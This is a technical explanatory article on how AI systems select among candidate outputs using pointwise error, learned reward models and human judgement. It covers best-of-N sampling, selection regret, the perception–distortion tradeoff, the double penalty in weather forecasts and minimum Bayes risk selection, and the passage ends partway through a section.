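# Pointwise error, learned reward models and human judgement as signals for selecting model outputs

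## How a system selects among candidate outputs

A generative AI model can produce many outputs for the same input. A language model can write a hundred summaries of one article, and a driving model can propose dozens of paths through one junction. Most uses need a single output, so the system has to choose among these *candidates*. The score or comparison it uses to choose is a *selection signal*.

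Systems mainly use three signals to select among candidate outputs. Pointwise error is the distance between a candidate and a known target, such as the path a human driver took. A reward model is a second model, usually trained on human comparisons, whose score predicts how good an output is. People can also judge the candidates directly. These signals often rank the same candidates differently, so the choice of signal affects what users receive and, where developers train on the selected outputs, what later models learn.

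### Where candidates come from

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so running the same prompt again usually gives different text.

Candidates can also come from several models. The response-selection benchmark in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) uses 5,000 prompts with answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the same model under different standing instructions, and a larger Llama model.

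A single training run can also supply candidates, because it produces a series of saved copies, or checkpoints, any of which could become the finished model. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, examined 75 runs with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. In the median run, the best checkpoint was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the worst.

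### Generate, score, pick

Selection takes three steps, and best-of-N is their plainest form. For an input $x$:

1. Draw $N$ candidates $y_1, \dots, y_N$ independently from the model.
2. Compute a score $s(x, y_i)$ for each one.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

If the signal is an error, the system instead selects the candidate with the lowest value. This procedure does not change the model, and it requires $N$ generations and $N$ scorings, while an ordinary reply requires one generation.

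Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, calculated how much drawing more candidates helps. Ignoring ties, the highest-scoring of $N$ candidates outscores a single fresh draw with probability $N/(N+1)$, because each of the $N+1$ outputs is equally likely to have the highest score. Four candidates give 80%, eight give 89%, and going from 32 to 64 adds only about 1.5 percentage points. The paper also gives a formula for how far this procedure moves a model's outputs from its ordinary ones. These win rates apply only to the score used for selection. Whether the winner is better by any other standard depends on the score.

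### What the winner is for

The most direct use of selection is at run time, when the system returns the best candidate to the user. *TokenPB* (2026) applies the same idea to a robot, scoring 16 candidate actions and executing the best one.

*Rejection sampling* uses the same generate-and-score steps to make training data. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual steps: generate $N$ completions for each prompt, score them with a reward model, keep the top ones, and fine-tune the model on those. The rule for choosing the top completions affects which prompts remain in the training set. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four completions each, taking the best completion for each prompt gives five examples, with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the five highest scores overall instead selects two completions for the third prompt and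 none for the fifth. The overall rule raises the average score of the training set, but it drops the prompts on which the model does worst. It also assumes that scores for different prompts share a scale, which training a reward model on comparisons within single prompts does not guarantee.

Lambert also proposes fine-tuning a second copy of the model on randomly chosen completions as a control. If the copy trained on reward-selected completions does no better, the scores or the samples carried no useful signal.

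Rejection sampling is routine in current models. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for physical-world agents, drew four candidates per query and kept those that passed a correctness test and further filters, which left about a million examples. *GLM-5* (2026) describes the same technique for its logic, coding and agent data.

Developers also use best-of-N to build preference pairs, each made of a chosen and a rejected response, from which reward models learn. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, describe two common methods. Both take the best of $N$ candidates as the chosen response, but one pairs it with a random other candidate and the other with the worst. They find that a larger $N$, besides improving the chosen response, widens the gap within each pair. It also concentrates the comparisons on responses near the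 top, so the data contain few comparisons among middling ones. They recommend a large $N$ when preference labels are scarce and a small one when generation is the bottleneck.

Some inputs yield no pair. *Q-Reflector* (2026) is a model that checks whether an action on a computer screen succeeded. Its developers sampled five responses to each of 880 inputs and paired right verdicts with wrong ones. They got 559 pairs, partly because the usable responses to some inputs all reached the same verdict.

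Choosing a checkpoint differs from choosing an output because the candidates are whole models and the score is an average over many validation inputs. The traditional score is validation loss, which is similar to pointwise error. It measures how low a probability the model gives each word-piece of a reference answer and averages the results. Validation loss often selects a poor checkpoint. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that validation loss began to worsen after one pass through the data, while reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving with further training. The team trained for 16 passes and chose the final fine-tuned model by reward-model score.

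In 10 of 11 runs on a question-answering task in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), the checkpoint after the first pass had the lowest validation loss, but the checkpoint with the most correct answers always came from the third pass or later. Choosing by loss would have lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points, with a median of 3.9. These figures are probably a little high, because the researchers used the same questions to find the best checkpoint and to measure the difference.

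On mathematics, Chang and colleagues found that choosing checkpoints by the accuracy of their generated answers beat choosing by loss by 0.71 points. The evidence that it beats keeping the last checkpoint is weaker, since the advantage was only 0.01 points, with a confidence interval from −0.33 to +0.35. Choosing by accuracy also takes more computation, because every checkpoint has to generate answers to the validation questions.

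### What each signal needs

**Pointwise error** needs a target $t$ of the same form as the candidate. Mean squared error, the most familiar version, is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(y_j - t_j)^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of elements, such as the pixels of an image or the positions along a path. The arithmetic costs almost nothing, although collecting targets can be expensive. The real restriction is availability. Targets exist for training data and for test sets, but usually not at run time: a system that already had the right answer would have no need to choose. A run-time selector therefore has to replace pointwise error with another signal, or predict what the error would be.

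A **reward model** scores each candidate in one pass, using only the input and the candidate, so a system can use it at run time on any number of candidates. Most of the expense comes earlier, in building the model. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and compare outputs, and its reward-model dataset covered 33,000 prompts. Training then fits scores to the comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one output is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores.

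**Human judgement** requires people, instructions and time, but no target, and judges can consider things that nobody wrote into a formula. Relative judgements are often easier to obtain than calibrated scores, as Pukdee and colleagues note, so many projects collect rankings. The InstructGPT labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, which produced 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. People cannot judge outputs quickly enough for a service that has to answer in seconds, so human judgement mostly affects run-time selection indirectly, through a reward model.

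Pointwise error is an output's distance from a target. Pointwise scoring gives each candidate a score without reference to the others, and it needs no target. Pairwise scoring instead compares two candidates at a time. A reward model typically learns from pairs but scores pointwise, while people can work either way.

Whether a judge scores responses separately or compares them directly can matter a good deal. Landesberg used the language model GPT-5 to judge 7,000 pairs of responses. When it scored each response separately from 0 to 100, the two scores tied in 59.8% of pairs. When the prompt asked which response was better, ties fell to 3.9%. Agreement with the reference labels, counting a tie as half right, rose from 60.5% to 80.6%, so much of the judge's apparent inability to tell responses apart came from coarse scores.

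### Proxies, oracles and regret

The score that selection uses is a *proxy*. *True quality* is what the selector is supposed to improve: correct answers, safe arrival, a summary that serves its reader. *Oracle selection* picks the truly best candidate in the pool. It is mainly a research tool, possible on test sets where the right answers are known, and it sets the upper limit for every selector that works from the same pool. *Selection regret* is the shortfall from that limit,

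$$\text{regret} = Q(y^{*}) - Q(\hat{y}),$$

where $Q$ is true quality, $y^{*}$ is the oracle's pick and $\hat{y}$ is the candidate that the signal selected.

The signals can rank the same outputs differently, as a made-up driving scene shows. A van has stopped in the lane ahead. Each candidate plan lists the car's sideways offset in metres after one, two, three and four seconds. The recorded human driver's offsets were 0, 1, 2 and 2. Ten raters each watch clips from a forward-facing camera and choose one plan. A full simulation of the scene gives each plan's true quality, from 0 to 1.

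| Plan | Offsets (m) | Mean squared error | Reward-model score | Raters' choices | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: moves out too little and hits the van | 0, 1, 1, 1 | **0.50** | 1.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| B: moves out early and passes with room | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 1.00 | 1.9 | 3 | 0.90 |
| C: stops behind the van | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.25 | **2.3** | 1 | 0.40 |
| D: passes, then cuts in close ahead of the van | 1, 2, 2, 0 | 1.50 | 1.6 | **5** | 0.70 |

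Pointwise error selects A, which matches the recording for two seconds and then runs a metre short: (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.50. The reward model gives its top score to C, which is safe but leaves the car stuck. The raters choose D, because the forward view does not show how little room it leaves the van. The oracle picks B. The regrets are

- pointwise error: 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80
- reward model: 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50
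- raters: 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20

A random pick would have an average quality of 0.525 and so a regret of 0.375, which is lower than the regret of two of the three signals here. With different numbers, any of the three could have done best, so ranking them requires an average over many inputs, not just one scene.

Such averages are easier to interpret alongside those for random choice and the oracle. Landesberg reports *recovery*, the share of the gap between the two that a selector closes. For the raters above, recovery is (0.70 − 0.525)/(0.90 − 0.525), or 47%. For the GPT-5 judge, which chose among four responses by scoring each one separately, it was 21%.

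A selector can find the best candidate more often than another and still have higher regret. *Reward Engine* (2026) compares two policies for software agents on a benchmark called Claw-Eval. Always keeping the revised output found a best candidate 66% of the time, with an average regret of 4.13 points. Selecting by reward found one only 59% of the time but had an average regret of 3.63, because its misses lost fewer points on average. The difference in average score is well within the statistical noise, so the result is more useful as an illustration of the two measures than as evidence for either policy.

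A selector can also have low regret and still return bad output, because regret compares its choice only with the best candidate in the pool. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the probability that a pool of $k$ candidates contains a correct one as $1-(1-q)^k$, where $q$ is the probability that each draw is correct. If $q$ is zero, neither more sampling nor better selection can produce a correct output.

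Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured both limits on 512 school mathematics questions, drawing 32 answers to each from a small one-billion-parameter model. A single answer was right 20.9% of the time. Oracle selection reached only 77.2%, because the model got the remaining questions wrong on every draw. If every question had been equally hard for the model, 32 draws would almost always have included a right answer. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer and needs neither a target nor a reward model, reached 45.5%. A checker with access to the correct answers, but with 10% of its verdicts flipped at random, reached 53.1%. A scorer that checked only the answer's format reached 21.3%, about the same as no selection.

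## What distance from a target measures and what it misses

In the van scene, the plan with the lowest mean squared error hit the van. The numbers were made up, but the mechanism is general. When an input has several good answers, the output with the lowest average error across them is some compromise, which can be a bad answer. The error formula determines which compromise that is.

### Squared error, absolute error and PSNR

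For a single number, the squared error of a candidate $y$ against a target $t$ is $(y-t)^2$, and the absolute error is $|y-t|$. Averaging over the elements of a larger output gives the mean squared error (MSE) defined earlier and the mean absolute error,

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}|y_j-t_j|.$$

Squared error gives large misses extra weight. One miss of 4 has the same total absolute error as four misses of 1, but its squared error is four times as large, 16 compared with 4.

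Image researchers usually convert MSE into the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), in decibels (dB):

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{M^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

where $M$ is the largest value a pixel can take. Higher is better. Halving the MSE adds about 3 dB, and cutting it to a tenth adds 10. At 20 dB a typical pixel is off by a tenth of the full brightness range, and at 30 dB by about 3%. PSNR only changes the scale, so it ranks the candidates for any one image exactly as MSE does and has the same blind spots.

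All these formulas compare each element only with the element in the same position. If an image of black and white stripes, with pixel values 0 and 1, is shifted sideways by one stripe, a viewer sees the same pattern, but every pixel is wrong and the MSE is 1, the worst possible. A plain grey rectangle, with every pixel at 0.5, has no stripes, yet its MSE is 0.25 and its PSNR is 6 dB higher than the shifted image's.

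### The answer that each formula favours

Suppose the target $T$ is uncertain given the input, because the same junction on another day would have produced a different recording. Write $\mu$ for the conditional mean, the average of $T$ given the input. For any candidate $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(T-c)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(T-\mu)^2] + 2(\mu-c)\,\mathbb{E}[T-\mu] + (\mu-c)^2 = \text{Var}(T) + (\mu-c)^2.$$

The middle term disappears because $T-\mu$ has mean zero. The variance of the target does not depend on $c$, so the expected squared error is lowest when $c=\mu$, where it equals that variance.

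Absolute error needs a different argument. Move $c$ up by a small step $h$. The error grows by $h$ for every target below $c$ and shrinks by $h$ for every target above it, so the expected error changes at the rate

$$\Pr(T<c)-\Pr(T>c).$$

The rate is zero when half the probability lies on each side, so the best candidate is the median.

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) calls an error function *consistent* for a statistic if reporting that statistic gives the lowest expected error, whatever the distribution. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. An absolute error that weights misses on one side more heavily is consistent for another quantile, such as the 90th percentile. Some statistics have no consistent error function, including conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure of losses in the worst cases.

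A mismatch between the statistic a forecaster reports and the error function can reverse a ranking. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared three forecasters. A statistician knew the process that generated the prices and reported the true conditional mean each day, a pessimist always forecast 0.05, and an optimist always forecast 5. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist came first on absolute error, by 0.96 to the statistician's 0.97, and the optimist came first on relative error (the miss divided by the forecast). The statistician lost on absolute error because the median minimises its expected value, and the statistician reported the mean. A forecaster with the same knowledge who reported the median had an absolute error of 0.86, lower than all three.

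So choosing an error function means choosing which answer to prefer, although people often choose it by habit. Gneiting counted 63 papers that scored forecasts in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review*, and 58 of them used squared error. Some recent work does match the error function to the answer being scored. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) reduces each predicted distribution to its median and scores that median by absolute error.

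### Two safe paths around an obstacle

A car has to pass an obstacle that sits at sideways position 0. Human drivers pass at −2 half the time and at +2 the other half, and both paths are safe.

| Candidate path | Squared error if the recording is −2 | Squared error if the recording is +2 | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (safe) | 0 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| 0 (hits the obstacle) | 4 | 4 | **4** | 2 |
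| +2 (safe) | 16 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

The mean of the two human paths is 0, so the path with the lowest expected squared error hits the obstacle. A path at position $c$ has an expected squared error of $c^2+4$, which rises as the car moves away from the obstacle towards safety.

When drivers choose −2 and +2 equally often, every position from −2 to +2 is a median and has an expected absolute error of 2, so the collision at 0 ties with both safe paths. If drivers chose +2 on 60% of days, +2 would minimise absolute error, with an expected error of 1.6. The collision would still score 2.0, which is better than the 2.4 for the safe path at −2. The position that minimises squared error would move only to the new mean, 0.4, still almost in front of the obstacle.

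In practice, a test scene has one recording, not a distribution. If that recording is +2 and the pool contains a path at +2, the selector returns that path because its error is zero. If the pool contains only the other two paths, the equally safe path at −2 has a squared error of 16 and the colliding path has a squared error of 4, so the selector returns the colliding path. Neither formula takes the obstacle into account. Displacement error, the usual score for driving plans, averages such distances along the whole path and has the same problem. So do word-overlap scores when a correct answer uses different words from the reference.

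Averaging can be avoided by scoring each candidate 0 if it matches the target exactly and 1 if it does not. The best candidate is then the single most probable answer, which is never a blend, but this score introduces a distortion of its own. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) demonstrated this with a set of pictures in which about one in eleven was blank and the rest were handwritten digits. They added noise to the pictures and restored each one by choosing the most probable original. As the noise grew, a larger share of the restored pictures were blank, because a blank is one specific picture, while the probability of a handwritten seven is spread over thousands of different sevens.

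### The perception–distortion tradeoff

Blau and Michaeli then asked whether any error formula could avoid the problem. They studied image restoration, in which blurring, noise or shrinking degrades an original image $T$, and an algorithm produces an output $Y$ from the degraded version alone.

*Distortion* is the average error $\mathbb{E}[\Delta(T,Y)]$. Here $\Delta$ can be any measure that is zero when the two images are identical and positive otherwise, so it covers squared error and many more elaborate formulas. *Perceptual quality* concerns the outputs as a collection, and does not depend on how well any one of them matches its original. It is the gap between the probability distribution of outputs, $p_Y$, and that of real images, $p_T$. The gap has a concrete meaning: if someone shows an observer one image, real or restored with equal chance, an ideal observer guesses which it is with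 probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{TV}(p_T,p_Y),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

The theorem concerns the smallest gap that any algorithm can reach when its distortion may not exceed $D$:

$$P(D)=\min\,\text{gap}(p_T,p_Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(T,Y)]\le D.$$

This function never increases as $D$ grows. If the measure of the gap is convex in the output distribution, as most common ones are, the function is convex too. When either error or realism is already near its best, a small further improvement in it then requires a large loss in the other.

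The first half of that result is weaker than it sounds, because loosening a limit can never make the best achievable result worse. Two companion theorems are more informative. Both assume that the degradation destroys information, so the original can't be recovered exactly. If a formula has a single best output for each input, those outputs may match the distribution of real images in one setting, but some arbitrarily small change in the setting breaks the match. If the formula has several best outputs, at least one way of choosing them fails to match. No choice of $\Delta$ therefore guarantees realistic output, though Blau and Michaeli found a milder conflict for measures that compare the content of images instead of their pixels.

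For squared error the tradeoff has an exact formula. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, measure the gap by the Wasserstein-2 distance, which pairs real images with outputs as cheaply as possible and takes the root mean squared distance within the pairs. Let $D^*$ be the lowest possible squared error, which the conditional mean achieves, and let $P^*$ be the gap at that point. The lowest error available at any gap $P$ is

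$$D(P)=D^*+\big(\max(0,\,P^*-P)\big)^2.$$

In the two-path example, always driving at 0 gives $D^*=4$. Every human path lies 2 away from it, so $P^*=2$. Perfect realism ($P=0$) raises $D$ to $4+2^2=8$, twice the minimum. A planner achieves this by choosing −2 or +2 at random.

The factor of two comes from counting the same uncertainty twice. Suppose a system draws its output at random from the distribution of targets given the input, a procedure called posterior sampling. The target differs from the conditional mean by some random amount. The output differs from it by another random amount, independent of the first and with the same variance. The variances add, so

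$$\mathbb{E}[(T-Y)^2]=\text{Var}(T)+\text{Var}(Y)=2\,\text{Var}(T).$$

A system that reproduces human behaviour perfectly has twice the squared error of one that always outputs the average, which is a loss of 3 dB in PSNR.

Making outputs realistic at most doubles the minimum squared error, and the increase can be smaller. Suppose an algorithm observes a Gaussian signal of variance 1 with added Gaussian noise of variance 1. Multiplying the observation by one half gives the lowest possible squared error, 0.5, but the outputs vary too little to look real. Multiplying by 0.71 instead restores the full variance and raises the error only to about 0.59. A posterior sample is just as realistic by this measure but has an error of 1. Freirich and colleagues conclude that posterior sampling usually adds more error than realism requires. It is the best realistic choice only when the input determines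 some components of the signal exactly and carries no information about the rest, as in the two-path example, where nothing in the scene indicates which side the human will take.

They also prove that blending the lowest-error output with the best realistic output, in fixed proportions, reaches every point on the optimal curve. In the two-path example, an equal blend makes the planner drive at −1 or +1, with an expected squared error of 5 and a gap of 1. This blend is on the optimal curve, but the planner crashes if the obstacle is wider than 2.

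Neither axis of the tradeoff measures safety, so selecting for safety requires measuring it directly. A planner that always passes at +2 never hits anything, but its expected squared error is 8, and an ideal observer could tell it from a human 75% of the time because humans pass on both sides. On the Wasserstein measure its gap is about 2.8, so it counts as less realistic than the planner that always hits the obstacle, whose gap is 2.

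### Evidence from restored images

The classic demonstration is now mostly of historical interest, since far better image models have replaced everything in it, but few experiments report both signals so completely. Ledig, Theis and colleagues (2016), in *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network*, enlarged photographs fourfold in each direction with several methods. They computed PSNR against the originals and asked 26 people to rate each result from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Two of the methods were their own. SRResNet learned by minimising squared error. SRGAN started from the same network and continued its training with two other signals: a distance between image features instead of pixels, and a second network that learned to tell its outputs from real photographs. These are the averages over 100 photographs:

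| Method | PSNR (dB) | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (repeats pixels) | 25.02 | 1.11 |
| Bicubic interpolation | 25.94 | 1.47 |
| SRCNN | 26.68 | 1.87 |
| SelfExSR | 26.83 | 1.89 |
| ESPCN | 27.02 | 2.01 |
| DRCN | 27.21 | 2.12 |
| SRResNet | **27.58** | 2.29 |
| SRGAN | 25.16 | **3.56** |
| Original photograph | – | 4.46 |

The seven methods other than SRGAN rank in the same order by PSNR as by the raters' scores. SRGAN ranks second from last by PSNR, barely ahead of repeating pixels, but the raters put it first by more than a full point. They were scoring quality rather than fidelity, so the table doesn't show whether SRGAN's sharp textures matched the original.

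On a smaller set of 14 images, Ledig and colleagues compared five versions of their two networks, trained with different objectives. As PSNR fell across these versions from 28.49 to 26.02 dB, the mean rating rose at every step, from 2.98 to 3.72. On a set of five images, the pattern was less regular, and no objective was significantly better than all the others.

Blau and Michaeli suggest why pointwise error and human judgement agree on weak methods but diverge on strong ones. They plotted 16 enlargement methods by distortion and by an automatic measure of naturalness, using six distortion measures in turn. In every plot, no method was both very accurate and very natural. Methods far from that combination can improve in accuracy and naturalness at once, so the two tend to change together. Methods close to it can improve one only by worsening the other. If this holds more widely, pointwise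 error is good at separating poor systems from decent ones but gets less reliable as the candidates improve. A team that validated PSNR against human ratings on weak models could not assume that the agreement would hold for strong ones.

*Flow Map Denoisers* (Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra, 2026) presents a single model with one setting that adjusts the tradeoff. The model learns a route from noise to clean images. An ordinary denoiser takes the direction of the route at the current point and extrapolates to the end, which gives the average of all the clean images that could explain the noisy one. This model instead uses the average direction over a longer stretch of the route. As that stretch lengthens, the output shifts from the blurred average towards one sharp image. In the paper's illustration with two equally likely solutions, the shortest stretch puts the output between them, like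 the path through the obstacle, and longer stretches recover both.

On photographs of animal faces with 90% of the pixels missing, moving the setting from one end to the other lowered PSNR from 24.99 to 23.23 dB, which means roughly 1.5 times the squared error. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how far a set of outputs is from a set of real images, improved from 13.49 to 9.11. On human faces, PSNR fell by 1.26 dB and the distance improved much less, from 48.88 to 46.79. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that the setting follows the optimal curve of Freirich and colleagues only for Gaussian data of a simple kind. On photographs the movement was mostly smooth, with exceptions such as filling in large missing squares. The model also took about 10 days to train, against 4 for an ordinary one on the same hardware. A setting like this makes it easy to generate candidates anywhere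 along the tradeoff, but choosing among them still requires deciding how much loss of accuracy is acceptable for the intended use.

### Blur and the double penalty in weather forecasts

Fine detail in a weather forecast matters physically, not only visually. Machine-learned models now rival or beat physics-based ones on average error, but those trained on squared error produce maps that are too smooth. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, trace the smoothness to the error measure used in training.

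Pointwise error penalizes a forecast twice for putting a storm in the wrong place, once for missing the storm where it was and again for predicting one where there was none. Forecasters call this the *double penalty*. A forecast with no storm is penalized only once. Suppose a storm of strength 1 is equally likely to be in any of ten grid squares. A forecast that puts a full-strength storm in one square has an average total squared error of 1.8, while an empty map has an error of 1.0. A map with strength 0.1 in every square has the lowest error, 0.9, although such weather never occurs.

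Subich and colleagues express the same point in terms of correlation. Scale the true weather to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let a forecast have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ with the truth. Its expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2+1-2\rho\sigma,$$

which is lowest at $\sigma=\rho$. A forecast that can achieve a correlation of only 0.5 therefore minimises its error by showing half of the real variation. Keeping all of it would raise the error from 0.75 to 1. As the correlation approaches zero, the ratio of those two errors approaches two, as it does for the random choice between two paths.

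Small weather patterns are harder to predict than large ones, so they lose the most strength in forecasts. Researchers examined this in GraphCast, a forecasting model from Google DeepMind, by splitting global weather maps into waves of different lengths. Its five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the real energy at wavelengths of about 1,250 km, although its grid squares are only about 28 km wide.

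They then changed the training error. Let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the energy of the forecast and of the truth at scale $k$, and $C_k$ the correlation between them at that scale. Mean squared error is equal to

$$\sum_k\Big[\big(\sqrt{A_k}-\sqrt{B_k}\big)^2+2\sqrt{A_kB_k}\,(1-C_k)\Big].$$

The first part penalises the wrong strength and the second penalises the wrong placement. But a model can shrink the second part by reducing $A_k$, without improving the placement. The new formula replaces $\sqrt{A_kB_k}$ with the larger of $A_k$ and $B_k$, so weakening the forecast below the real strength no longer shrinks the second part.

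The researchers trained GraphCast with this formula for about 26 more GPU-days and estimated that its effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. The ratio of these figures is not an exact measure of the gain because they use different definitions. The 1,250 km figure is the scale at which the original model loses a quarter of its energy, while 160 km is the scale at which the retrained model starts to show more energy than the real atmosphere. Two control copies still support the main claim. They received the same extra training, one with ordinary squared error and one with absolute error, and both stayed too smooth, though absolute error helped somewhat at middle scales.

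Hurricane forecasts show that squared error captures where a storm is but misses how strong it is. For the 2022 season, the original and the retrained model located tropical cyclones equally well. Both placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km five days ahead, because predictable large-scale winds steer such storms. The original model's storms were too weak, increasingly so at longer range, while the retrained model's were about as strong as those in the reference weather analysis. However, the new formula made short-range rainfall forecasts worse, probably because rain is local and never negative, so splitting it into waves describes it poorly.

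The smoothing does not seem to be unique to GraphCast. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) compared ten forecasting models of varied design in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, a preprint mainly from the energy trader RWE. All the models trained on squared error lost fine-scale energy. The models also underestimated extreme events, and the error grew as events became more extreme.

Blurring can mislead evaluation as well as training, because a forecaster can improve a mean squared error score just by smoothing the map. One response is to use neighbourhood scores, which compare, for example, how much of the area around each point has heavy rain. A forecast that misplaces a storm by a few kilometres then loses little. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score* (2026) examines two such scores, because it was unclear whether all neighbourhood scores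 handle the double penalty equally well. It recommends the Brier divergence version for events that either happen or do not.

### When pointwise error is the right signal

These problems all come from uncertainty about the target. When the input determines the answer, the mean, the median and the most probable value coincide, and a perfect output is both accurate and realistic. Pointwise error is then a sound measure of quality, as when a model estimates the distance to a parked car or restores a lightly scratched photograph. A little uncertainty does little harm. In tests by Zilberstein and colleagues on face images with slight noise, the most accurate and the most realistic settings gave nearly the same results, and the difference grew as they added noise.

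Error also suits a physical quantity when the user acts on the number and larger misses do more harm, as with tomorrow's noon temperature. The forecast doesn't need to look like a typical temperature. In the GraphCast experiment, the original model's temperatures two metres above the ground were barely smoothed and had realistic extremes, probably because their fine detail depends largely on land elevation, which the model receives as an input. With the same error function, the model's surface winds were too weak across the whole range.

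For a physical quantity, the error formula should depend on the consequences of a miss. A reservoir manager who adds up daily inflow forecasts needs means, because they sum to the mean of the total, whereas medians do not in general sum to the median of the total. A power company for which a shortage costs nine times as much as an equal surplus needs the 90th percentile of demand, so it needs an absolute error that weights underprediction nine times as heavily as overprediction.

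A third use of distance from a target is to check for invented detail. A model that produces sharp images from poor inputs has to fill in missing detail, which may be false. Ledig and colleagues warned that such methods might not suit medicine or surveillance, and Blau and Michaeli give medical imaging as a case where accuracy comes first. In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) proved that perfect realism requires at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem. They measure uncertainty by the spread of the restoration error, using a quantity from information theory called entropy power.

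This is consistent with the earlier result that realism requires at most twice the minimum squared error, because the two results use different standards of realism. Blau and Michaeli require only that the outputs as a whole resemble real images, while Cohen and colleagues require the outputs for each particular input to vary as the possible originals do. Only posterior sampling meets that stricter standard, and its squared error is always twice the minimum.

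On a test set with known originals, a high pointwise error can help identify a convincing but inaccurate image. Harmless differences, such as blades of grass in new positions, also raise the error, so it works better as a prompt for a closer look than as a final ranking. The average also has to cover the relevant area. Suppose a model restores a medical scan of a million pixels perfectly, except for a false spot of 20 by 20 pixels that is wrong by half the brightness range. The MSE over the whole scan is 0.0001 and the PSNR is 40 dB, far above any value in the table of enlarged photographs. The PSNR over the spot alone is 6 dB.

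## Selecting by error when no target is available

Without a target, a system can estimate each candidate's pointwise error from its distance to the other candidates. It can also use a second model, trained on past cases that had targets, to predict which candidates have low error.

### Agreement among candidates

If a system knew the probabilities of all possible targets $T$, it could pick the candidate $y$ with the lowest expected error, $\mathbb{E}[\Delta(T,y)]$. Statisticians call this quantity the Bayes risk. The system does not know those probabilities, but the outputs of a generative model are, in effect, guesses about what the target might be. *Minimum Bayes risk selection* therefore puts the $N$ candidates in place of the unknown targets and picks

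$$\hat{y}=\arg\min_{y_i}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Delta(y_j,y_i).$$

Here $\Delta$ can be any distance, or a similarity score with its sign reversed. The best-known use is machine translation, where $\Delta$ compares sentences.

For squared distance, the algebra that gave the conditional mean in the previous section gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(y_j-y_i)^2 = V+(y_i-\bar{y})^2,$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the candidates and $V$ is their variance. Since $V$ is the same for every candidate, the method picks the candidate nearest the mean. Suppose a model answers one question five times, with 2, 2, 4, 7 and 15. The mean is 6 and the variance is 23.6.

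| Candidate | Average squared distance | Average absolute distance | Share of answers that differ from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (drawn twice) | 39.6 | 4.0 | **0.6** |
| 4 | 27.6 | **3.6** | 0.8 |
| 7 | **24.6** | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 15 | 104.6 | 9.0 | 0.8 |

Squared distance selects 7, which is nearest the mean, and absolute distance selects 4, the median. Without the outlying 15, the mean would be 3.75 and squared distance would select 4 instead.

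The last column is majority voting. It uses a distance of 0 between identical answers and 1 between different ones, so an answer's average distance is one minus its share of the vote, and the most common answer is selected. On reasoning problems, the software compares only the final answers, because two correct solutions rarely use the same words. Researchers call this version *self-consistency*. Voting suits numbers and multiple-choice answers, but two summaries or two driving paths almost never match exactly, so they need a graded distance. Voting only counts answers, while a symmetric graded distance needs $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons, or 2,016 for 64 candidates, which takes a lot of computation if a large model produces each distance.

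Minimum Bayes risk selection always returns one of the candidates, never a blend of them, but with squared distance it still favours the middle of the pool. Suppose four candidates pass the obstacle in the earlier example at −2, −2, +2 and +2, and a fifth drives into it at 0. The colliding path is selected because its average squared distance from the pool is 3.2, compared with 7.2 for each safe path. In the van scene, the method selects plan A, just as distance from the recording did. Plan A has an average squared error of 1.06 against the pool, compared with 1.44 for D, 2.19 for C and 2.69 for B. Its path runs between stopping and passing, which is why it hits the van and also why it is closest to the other plans.

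### Shared mistakes and minority answers

Agreement shows what a model tends to produce, which may not be correct. Drawing more candidates reduces the effect of chance but leaves the model's bias in place. Let $m$ be the average of the model's outputs for an input and $\mu$ the true conditional mean. With many candidates, selection by squared distance usually settles close to $m$, where the expected squared error is

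$$\text{Var}(T)+(m-\mu)^2.$$

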